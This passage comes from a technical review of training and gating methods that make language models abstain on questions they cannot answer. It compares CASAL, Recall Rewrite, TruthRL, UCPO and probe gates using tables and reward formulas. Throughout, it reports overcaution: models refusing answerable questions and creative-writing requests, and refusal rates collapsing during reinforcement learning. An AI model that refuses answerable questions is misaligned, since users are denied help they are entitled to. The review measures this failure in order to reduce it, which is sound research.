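In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with always-on steering at different layers. Both reduced wrong answers to unknown questions, but always-on steering reduced accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, whereas CASAL kept it at roughly 70% to 80% or more in layers 10 to 20. This fits the argument that a constant push affects known and unknown questions alike. Still, both methods reduced wrong answers most in layers 10 to 20, so the drop at layer 30 probably overstates how much worse always-on steering would be in practice.

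The strongest evidence of transfer comes from training on TriviaQA and testing on EntityQA, the questions about players, films, cities and songs from *Do I Know This Entity?*. The table compares CASAL with supervised fine-tuning on target replies, DPO (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies) and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning).

| Tested on EntityQA | Wrong attempts on unknown questions | Refusals on known questions | Accuracy on known questions |
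|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

CASAL does best on all three measures, and its over-abstention is less than half that of supervised fine-tuning. Its refusal rate and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably counts only the questions the model answered.

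It is unclear how much CASAL improved on the untrained model. Wrong attempts appear to drop from 50.7% to 11.7%, but the baseline may be a copying error. The paper's figures for the untrained model on this test, 50.74% wrong attempts and 95.82% accuracy, are identical to those it gives for the web questions in TriviaQA. Elsewhere, it gives the untrained model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%. The comparison between the trained models doesn't depend on this baseline.

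CASAL's advantage is smaller in other transfer tests. After training on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, CASAL reduced wrong attempts on TriviaQA's web questions from 50.7% to 32.4%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them to 35.4%. Refusals on known questions rose from 7.9% to 11.7% with CASAL and to 15.1% with supervised fine-tuning. In transfer between two groups of PopQA questions, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on every measure. The evidence that CASAL trains efficiently is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning does.

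Yang and colleagues also publish sample replies from Llama 3.1 8B after training. When asked about Father Jean Bernard's religion, the model replied in all ten samples that it lacked information or couldn't verify the answer. In four of them, it also mentioned someone else with a similar name. A model can abstain and still make new factual claims in the same reply.

### Removing unknown claims from long answers

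Training examples for chat models are often paragraphs, which can mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't. Refusing to answer because of one unlearned fact would discard the rest, so some researchers edit the answers claim by claim.

An and colleagues credit the idea behind Probe-Tuning to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. Newman's team had a model write ten answers about each subject, then split the answers into single claims. A probe then used the model's hidden states at a middle layer to predict whether each claim was true. The team removed the claims the probe predicted were false, had another model join the rest into a new answer, and used a refusal if no claims were left. They then trained the original model on these edited answers.

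For comparison, the model was also trained on the same answers filtered by checking each claim against Wikipedia. On biographies, 29.6% of the claims from the untuned Mistral 7B were correct. This rose to 69.5% with the Wikipedia filter and 76.6% with the probe, although the probe left more false claims in the training data. Training on text from Wikipedia reached only 54.9%. One explanation is that training on true claims the model doesn't know still leads it to write beyond its knowledge.

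The answers also became much shorter. The untuned model made about 63 claims per biography and almost never refused. After training with the probe filter, it made about 10 and refused 29% of the time. The number of correct claims per answer fell from roughly 19 to 8. The researchers had shortened the training answers to make the comparison between filters fair, so not all of this loss is due to the probe. The gains carried over between the three subjects, though training on the same subject generally worked better.

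*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model can recall each claim instead of using hidden states. Its method, Recall Rewrite, starts with human-written answers to 3,468 chat prompts. A stronger model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

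They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with an earlier method that keeps claims the model gives a high probability. All three versions of Qwen3 4B then wrote about each of 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark and 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The numbers of unsupported claims below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| | WildHalu: supported claims | Unsupported | Refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Unsupported | Refusals |
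|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8,059 | 2,460 | 2 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| Probability filter | 8,111 | 1,880 | 0 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 1,160 | 55 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gives the most trustworthy text, but it also loses supported claims, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the subject. On biographies, it removes about 7,000 unsupported claims and loses 2,500 supported ones. On WildHalu, it loses more supported claims than it removes unsupported ones. The probability filter, which takes less compute, removes fewer unsupported claims but loses almost no supported ones.

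The headline score for Recall Rewrite on biographies rises from 34.1 to 76.4, but each refusal counts as a perfect answer. The 252 refusals out of 500 contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a more conservative policy.

They also isolated the effect of unknown claims by keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed while varying how many of the remaining factual claims the model knew.

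| Share of known claims in training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Training on the same number of refusals led to 214 refusals in one case and 4 in another. The model seems to learn when to refuse from the contrast between the refusals and the answers in its training data. Refusals line up with missing knowledge if the answers contain only facts the model knows, but this contrast disappears if the answers are also full of unknown facts. Answers in which half the claims were known did hardly better than answers with none, which suggests that a filter has to be fairly strict. The experiment didn't control for the length of the answers, which also differed somewhat.

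The refusals learned with Recall Rewrite generalize to questions about invented things, but the model also refuses more answerable questions. On a test set where made-up words replace nouns in half of the questions, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Based on the published precision, refusals of answerable questions rose from about 24% to about 47%. On questions with false premises, correct refusals rose by 7.5 percentage points and needless ones by about 11. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

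### When the prompt contains documents

A model's knowledge boundary depends on what is in the prompt. A model that has learned to refuse questions it can't answer from memory should answer them when a search finds the right document. It should also ignore useless documents when it already knows the answer.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested both situations with Qwen2.5 7B on Chinese factual questions. They compared the untuned model with one trained by R-Tuning and one they trained on prompts containing irrelevant documents. For the latter, the target was the right answer if the model could give it without documents and "I don't know" otherwise. Over-abstention here is the refusal rate on questions the model usually answers correctly from memory. Overall accuracy counts right answers and appropriate refusals.

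| | No documents: over-abstention | Accuracy | Ten irrelevant: over-abstention | Accuracy | One relevant, nine irrelevant: over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0% | 42.7% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 45.7% | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 48.7% | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |

Irrelevant documents made even the untuned model refuse a third of the questions it could answer, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Training with irrelevant documents reduced these refusals, but the model then relied less on good documents. When one document was relevant, the untuned model had the highest accuracy. A developer whose search engine usually finds the answer might therefore do better without refusal tuning.

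An and colleagues tested their own tuned models in a similar setting, with a passage that contained the answer. When both methods used the hidden state at the end of the question, GeoDe scored slightly higher than Probe-Tuning on their reliability measure, at 61.8 against 61.0. But Probe-Tuning lost far fewer right answers. Out of 100 questions, the untuned model got about 71 right and 29 wrong. GeoDe got 52 right and 9 wrong, so it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Probe-Tuning got 67 right and 13 wrong, so it lost 4 right answers and avoided 16 wrong ones. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, GeoDe would score about the same as the untuned model, and Probe-Tuning would score about 12 points more.

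It is hard to say which method is better when documents are involved, because the result depends on the probe's position. When both methods used the hidden state after the answer, GeoDe got 56 right and 9 wrong, and Probe-Tuning got 55 right and 12 wrong.

Zhou and colleagues got their best results by adding a gate to the tuned model. The gate first measures how much the model's sampled answers disagree without any documents. If they mostly agree, the system answers from the model's memory. Otherwise it checks whether the documents reduce the disagreement, and abstains if the model still seems to lack the answer. For the model trained on irrelevant documents, the gate raised overall accuracy from 62.0% to 72.9% and reduced over-abstention from 27.0% to 17.6% in tests with ten irrelevant documents. However, the system must again sample several answers to every question, with and without documents.

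## Probe gates and trained abstention compared at equal coverage

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model gets about 5% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. Neither the share right nor the share wrong shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, and the same is true for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

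*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* criticises the usual scores for abstention training. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer. The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, counts it the same as a right answer, so a model can lower its rate by abstaining at random. A fair test needs equal coverage, which is easy to arrange because a researcher can set a gate's threshold so that it answers as many questions as the trained model.

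### Better answers or better choices

At a fixed coverage, a method can lower risk by improving the answers or by making a better choice of which ones to withhold. A short calculation separates the two. Suppose the original model gets a share r₀ of N questions wrong. After training or gating, the number of wrong answers left is

r₀N − (net corrections) − (withheld questions that the original model got wrong).

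Net corrections are the wrong answers that became right minus the right answers that became wrong. Dividing by the cN questions that still get an answer gives the risk:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

G_ans is the number of net corrections per answer given. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

In the earlier example, the model got 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the gate withheld 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. So r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.7, G_dis is 0.8, and G_ans is zero because a gate changes no answers. The risk is 0.571 − 0.343, or 22.9%. If training also makes 35 net corrections among the 700 answers shown, G_ans is 0.05 and the risk falls to 17.9%, even though the model is no better at choosing what to withhold. To reach 17.9% through better choices alone, the gate would have to withhold 275 wrong answers out of 300.

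### How TruthRL teaches abstention

TruthRL is the method that benefits most clearly from better answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is better when p is below one half.

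The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the model learns to abstain. If the group also contains two right answers, the mean reward rises to 0.25 and the abstention's advantage becomes −0.30, so the model learns to answer. A binary reward gives −1 to abstentions as well, so the model would learn nothing from the first group.

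Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages without retrieved documents:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

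R-Tuning and TruthRL happen to have nearly the same coverage here, and TruthRL is far better. Comparing TruthRL with the original model is less informative, because the original model answered 85% of questions and TruthRL answered 52%. A gate on the original model could also have lowered its coverage to 52% by withholding answers to another third of the questions.

### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

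*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares probe gates with trained abstention on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the only one of the three with built-in reasoning. The models answer questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without being given documents. For each of the nine model-dataset pairs, the researchers trained a TruthRL model and set several gates on the original model to the same coverage.

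On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL withheld were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a gate that used the answer's token probabilities, and 74.8% for one that asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score. Semantic entropy, computed from ten extra answers, reached 84.6%. TruthRL therefore chose which questions to withhold much better than the token-probability gate, which takes the least compute, and about as well as semantic entropy. The rest of its advantage came from 5.1 net corrections per 100 answers given.

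A probe on the original model's hidden states had an average risk of 31.5%, about the same as semantic entropy's 31.3%. Neither gate changes the model's answers, so the two must be about equally good at selecting which answers to keep. TruthRL's average risk was 26.9%.

### Training for accuracy, then gating

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should produce it too. The researchers tested this with TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained each model using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a new correctness probe to the trained model's hidden states at the end of its answer and used the probe as a gate.

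The probe has to be refitted after accuracy training because training changes the hidden states. This training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine settings, but on Llama it often made token probabilities and semantic entropy much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The refitted probe was less affected.

The comparison also includes R-Tuning and *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining as training goes on. Each row of the table gives the average risk over the nine settings, with every gate set to the coverage of the trained model named on the left.

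| | Trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
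| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a gate on a model with no extra training. The set-up may partly explain UCPO's poor result, because it sampled five replies per question, while Zeng and colleagues used eight.

Accuracy training with a probe gate had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. The average advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where the probe gate had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the two models without built-in reasoning, it had lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons, and its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. That gap would grow to about 0.7 points without one weak TruthRL model, Llama on PopQA with a reward of 0.5.

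The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent. They cover only nine settings, and in each, one accuracy-trained model is compared with three TruthRL models that were trained with different rewards but have similar coverage. Each result appears to come from a single training run. The results are good evidence that accuracy training with a gate can match TruthRL on short factual questions, and weaker evidence that it does better on a model that reasons before answering.

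### Why a trained model's coverage is hard to change

An operator can change a gate's threshold in a moment. The obvious equivalent for TruthRL is to retrain with a different reward for abstaining, but this barely worked in the same study. Coverage varied by less than 5 points across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in eight of the nine settings. In a finer test on Qwen2.5, the models answered nearly everything at a reward of −1, which penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and higher rewards then changed it little and in no consistent direction.

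GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains part of this. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and one abstention. The abstention's advantage is +2 whether its reward is 0.5 or −0.9, which is only 0.1 better than a wrong answer. In such groups, any abstention reward above −1 gives the same push toward abstaining.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a matching result for models that already abstain on almost everything. When GRPO samples a group of G replies from such a model, the group contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, however large the penalty for errors. A penalty of 4.5 should make a model answer only when it has more than an 82% chance of being right, but once answers are rare, GRPO trains the model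 as if the penalty were 1 and the cutoff 50%.

Coverage varied more when Wei and colleagues changed the abstention reward on CRAG with retrieved documents. It fell from 85% at a reward of −0.5 to 76% at 0 and 66% at 0.5. The narrow range in the newer study may therefore depend on the questions or training details.

### How coverage can collapse

Che and colleagues also describe a more extreme failure, in which a model learns to refuse questions it can answer. In their analysis, the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is an adjustable number and σ is the function that turns a probe's total into a score between 0 and 1. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and the model is right with probability q, the reward pushes v with a force of

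σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · ((1 + λ)q − λ).

The second factor has the correct sign, positive when answering is better than abstaining and negative when it is worse. The first factor controls the size of the update. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and close to zero when it almost never answers.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model. This penalty pulls v back, but its pull contains the same first factor as the reward's, so both fade together and a model that has stopped answering gets almost no signal to start again.

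In a real model, v falls even on questions the model can answer because questions share weights. If each question had its own v, this wouldn't happen. Suppose 30% of the training questions are easy, with q = 0.9, and 70% are hard, with q = 0.2. With λ = 1, answering earns 0.8 on the easy questions and −0.6 on the hard ones, which averages −0.18. The hard questions pull the shared part of v down, which lowers v on the easy questions too.

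Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

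A single run on the 7B model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a final median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training for thousands of steps in case the model recovered.

The experiment was simpler than real abstention training because the researchers restricted the first token to two options, answering or refusing. Its result also didn't occur in TruthRL, whose models still answered 20% to 90% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoids this result because its penalty is already 1, so GRPO can't distort it, and because its training data may contain enough questions that the model can answer.

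Their remedy resembles a probe gate. The model answers every question during training and also reports a confidence c, and the operator applies a threshold only afterwards. The reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence, but alone it would also reward getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the first earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1.

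In the experiments, confidence came from a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. During training, the share of easier questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% on the 1.5B model and reached 98% on the 7B model.

### Changing the reward during training

UCPO is designed to fix the problem without a separate gate. Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed reward for abstaining could push a model towards always answering or always abstaining. Qwen3 8B, which solves most of the maths problems they used, almost never abstained. Llama 3.1 8B, which solves few of them, came to abstain on nearly all of its training problems when the reward for abstaining was at least halfway between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer.

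They blame the first extreme on a bias in GRPO. With rewards of 1 for right, 0 for wrong and r for abstaining, an abstention gets a negative advantage when

P_right > (r / (1 − r)) · P_wrong,

where P_right and P_wrong are the shares of right and wrong answers in the group. But this is also exactly the condition under which answering earns more on average than abstaining. At r = 0.5, it means that right answers outnumber wrong ones. To that extent GRPO is doing what the reward asks, and a developer who wants more caution could ask for it with a higher r.

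UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It sets the advantage of an abstention to γ times that of a right answer, with

γ = (P_wrong / (P_abstain + P_wrong)) · (1 − P_abstain) − (P_right / (P_right + P_wrong)) · P_abstain.

For a group of eight responses with two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions, γ is 0.42, and training encourages abstaining. With four right answers, one wrong answer and three abstentions, γ is −0.14, and training discourages abstaining. On the maths problems, Llama trained this way abstained 39% of the time, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 19% to 28%. So UCPO avoids total abstention, though the results at matched coverage suggest it doesn't choose well which factual questions to answer.

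Other methods adjust the incentive to abstain in similar ways. *TIAR* (2026) adds a bonus to abstentions when most answers in the group are wrong and penalizes them when most are right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, sets the reward for abstaining on each question based on the model's estimated chance of being right, and lowers it if the model starts to abstain too often.

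### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A developer might instead tell the model how sure it has to be. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should make the model abstain more often.

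Fine-tuning helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it wasn't trained on, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions were fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the first version answered 1% of questions, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 90%.

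Moon's external gate, which used the model's recalibrated probability that its own answer was true, answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Raising the threshold of such a gate never increases the number of questions it answers, so the operator can control coverage, but this doesn't guarantee that the answers shown are good enough.

### Training a selector instead of the answerer

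A gate can also be a trained model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares such a selector with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B. The reward was 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, where τ is the required confidence. The researchers trained four versions of the model with this kind of reward, three times each. For the selector, they kept the model's answers unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter on 8,000 sampled answers to predict which were right. A simpler filter used the original model's own probability that its answer was true. The table gives results on TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

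| | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter on the original model | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5%–46.3% | 22.1%–31.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

One of the reinforcement-learning versions had a coverage of 31.0%, almost the same as the selector's, and a risk of 25.7%. Out of 100 questions, each answered about 31, but the trained model got about 8 of those wrong and the selector between 4 and 5.

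The difference is large, but the training wasn't equal. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement-learning run from 504, although a run took about two hours and a selector well under an hour. The differences among the reinforcement-learning versions also changed sign from one run to the next, so any comparison based on single runs calls for caution. On Natural Questions, where the researchers reused the TriviaQA calibration, the selector scored slightly below a system that never answers.

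The study suggests another reason why the penalty in the reward may not change a model's behavior. If all eight sampled replies are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean cancels the change. The penalty has a direct effect only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

### Counting the answers each method loses

Two methods with the same G_ans can affect users very differently, because G_ans is a net figure. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted each change. All methods started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which answered multiple-choice questions about images and could abstain by choosing "none of the above". The probe gate used the model's scores for every possible first token, which come directly from its last hidden state. Zhang set the gate's threshold by how many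 correct answers it was allowed to lose on calibration questions. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| | Abstains on unanswerable | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | | |
| Probe gate, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Probe gate, losses of 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Probe gate, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
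| Fine-tuning with an added image–text signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Plain abstention fine-tuning | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

Fine-tuning with the added signal lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but 62 people who used to get a right answer would no longer get one. The gate with a 0.5% allowance did better on both counts. Plain fine-tuning is harder to judge because it abstained correctly far more often than that gate but also lost far more right answers. The default gate did both even more often. A threshold between those of the two gates might match plain fine-tuning, but Zhang didn't report one.

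On a new set of diagrams, plain fine-tuning looked better. It lost 4 right answers out of 912 questions and corrected 5 wrong ones. It also abstained correctly 4.9 percentage points more often than the gate with the 0.5% allowance, though that gate lost no right answers.

### When training is the better choice

When a model has been trained to abstain, API customers get its abstentions without needing access to hidden states or paying for ten extra answers. Accuracy training with semantic entropy doesn't need hidden states either, and its average risk was within 0.2 points of TruthRL's, but each question costs several times as much to answer.

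Abstention training can also make a model more useful on questions unlike those it was trained on. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues' TruthRL model got 84.6% of school mathematics problems right and 12.7% wrong, compared with 83.0% and 16.3% for the original model. The R-Tuning model, however, abstained on 91% of the problems after training on the same CRAG questions.

Moon cites 2025 work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained separately for each error penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. If an application can tolerate very few errors and the penalty for them is fixed, its developer has less need for adjustable coverage and more reason to train a model for that penalty.

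The two approaches can also be combined. TAPS fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL gave on Qwen3 8B and withheld the least certain ones. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, this sometimes had a lower risk than using a probe on a model trained for accuracy. It did worse near TruthRL's coverage and could never exceed that coverage, because there is no answer to show when the model has said "I don't know".

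## Whether the internal signals carry over to new kinds of questions

The comparisons at equal coverage mostly tested each method on questions like those it was built on. Users also ask other kinds of questions, and operators rarely have labelled examples of them in advance. When a gate fails on new questions, it sometimes needs only a new threshold, but in other cases it has almost no signal to use.

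### Cues in the wording

A probe can score well by detecting how a question is phrased. On SelfAware, the words of the questions alone give an AUROC of 0.87, so wording may largely explain why Wagner's probes score almost perfectly there. When Wagner applied the probes to CREPE's forum questions without retraining, their AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.70.

Poor transfer accounts for less than half of that drop. Logistic probes trained on CREPE reached only 0.69 to 0.73, and the SelfAware probes scored at most 0.06 lower. The SelfAware probes also beat a classifier trained on the words of CREPE's questions, which reached 0.59. The two datasets therefore seem to share a modest signal of unanswerability, and SelfAware's distinctive wording makes that signal look much stronger than it is.

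Wagner tested this further with ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The questions about invented countries share no vocabulary or genre with SelfAware's unanswerable ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the only model in this test, a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on the country questions, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. But the model's output confidence scored higher on the country questions, at 0.90, because it drops for names the model can identify as fictional, so an operator would not need a probe for questions like these.

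A stricter control uses the matched groups of statements from Wagner's gate on Gemma. In each group about capitals, one statement is true, one gives the same country the wrong capital, and one concerns a country such as Nauru or Comoros that the model is unlikely to know well. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma identified the obscure countries with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00 for capitals, languages and currencies. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B reached 0.80 for capitals and 0.87 for languages. Output confidence was near or below chance throughout.

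Wording can't explain these results, but fame might, because Wagner chose the obscure countries by prominence rather than by testing what the model knew. However, the AUROC was still 0.96 on 30 groups matched by population, where the measure of prominence was at chance. Wagner fitted and tested each detector on the same kind of fact, so these tests don't show that the signal transfers to other kinds of facts.

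*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a control for testing whether a probe transfers. It trains a wording-only classifier on the same source dataset as the probe and tests both, unchanged, on the same target, where the probe has to beat the classifier. The paper applied this control to Llama 2 probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words, compared with 49% for the wording classifier, which is strong evidence of transfer.

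The same probes did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" makes every true comparison false, so a rule learned from which numbers come first in true "larger than" statements will always give the wrong answer on "smaller than" ones. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe had apparently learned something close to that rule.

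Answers can also contain cues. HaluEval, a popular test of hallucination detectors, pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on its question-answering part. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached 0.98 in *PARALLAX* using only the similarity between answer texts. Their probe scored 0.96 on the original HaluEval answers and 0.62 on answers that a model generated freely. The lower figure is more relevant because a gate in use has to judge freely generated answers.

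### When only the threshold is wrong

A probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions in a new dataset even when its old threshold no longer works. Suppose that answerable questions in one dataset average 0 along an unanswerability direction and unanswerable ones average 2, so the operator sets the threshold at 1. In a second dataset, the averages are 3 and 5. The direction separates the two classes as well as before, but nearly every question now scores above 1, so the model abstains on almost all of them. Raising the threshold to 4 fixes the problem.

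In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva trained detectors of unanswerable questions on each of four datasets that pair questions with passages, then tested each detector on all four. Logistic regression detected about 87% of unanswerable questions in the dataset it was trained on, and the difference-in-means direction detected 82% to 84%. On the other datasets, the share detected fell by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression and 7.4% for the direction.

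The share of unanswerable questions caught can mislead on its own, since a gate that blocks every question catches them all. The researchers therefore also averaged the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. By this measure, the direction outperformed logistic regression by 1.8% to 11.9% on three of the four datasets when they were unseen.

The exception was MuSiQue, where logistic regression did better by 8.4% to 12.2%. Its questions combine several facts, and its unanswerable versions replace one or more necessary paragraphs with similar ones. Much of the evidence may remain, which could make the missing part hard to detect with a simple direction. Steering with Dr. No also failed to help on MuSiQue.

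Lavi and colleagues then kept each direction but chose a new threshold for each target dataset. This improved results on unseen datasets by 2.7% to 23.7%. On average, the improved results were within 2.6% of those achieved by directions derived from the target datasets. Choosing each threshold required 800 labelled questions from the target dataset, half of them unanswerable.

A smaller sample might be enough, because a threshold is only one number, but the estimate would be less precise. If a gate blocks 20% of answerable questions, a sample of 400 such questions measures that rate to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 8. For a correctness gate, the operator would also need to run the model on the sample and mark its answers.

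The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for the same directions on SelfAware and CREPE, which supply no passages.

| Source of direction | SelfAware: old threshold | New threshold | CREPE: old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

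A new threshold makes the directions fairly useful on SelfAware. It helps about as much on CREPE, but the results there are still poor compared with the roughly 50% that random guessing would score on a balanced set. As in Wagner's tests, false premises produce only a weak signal.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) offers a possible reason why a difference in means transfers better than logistic regression. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, most of the hallucination signal was a single shift between the average hidden states for the two classes. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Classifiers that used all dimensions did better than the shift alone, mostly because they accounted for how the dimensions vary together. Those patterns may differ between datasets, which would hurt logistic regression more than a difference in means.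 Lee and colleagues didn't test transfer, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### When the direction changes

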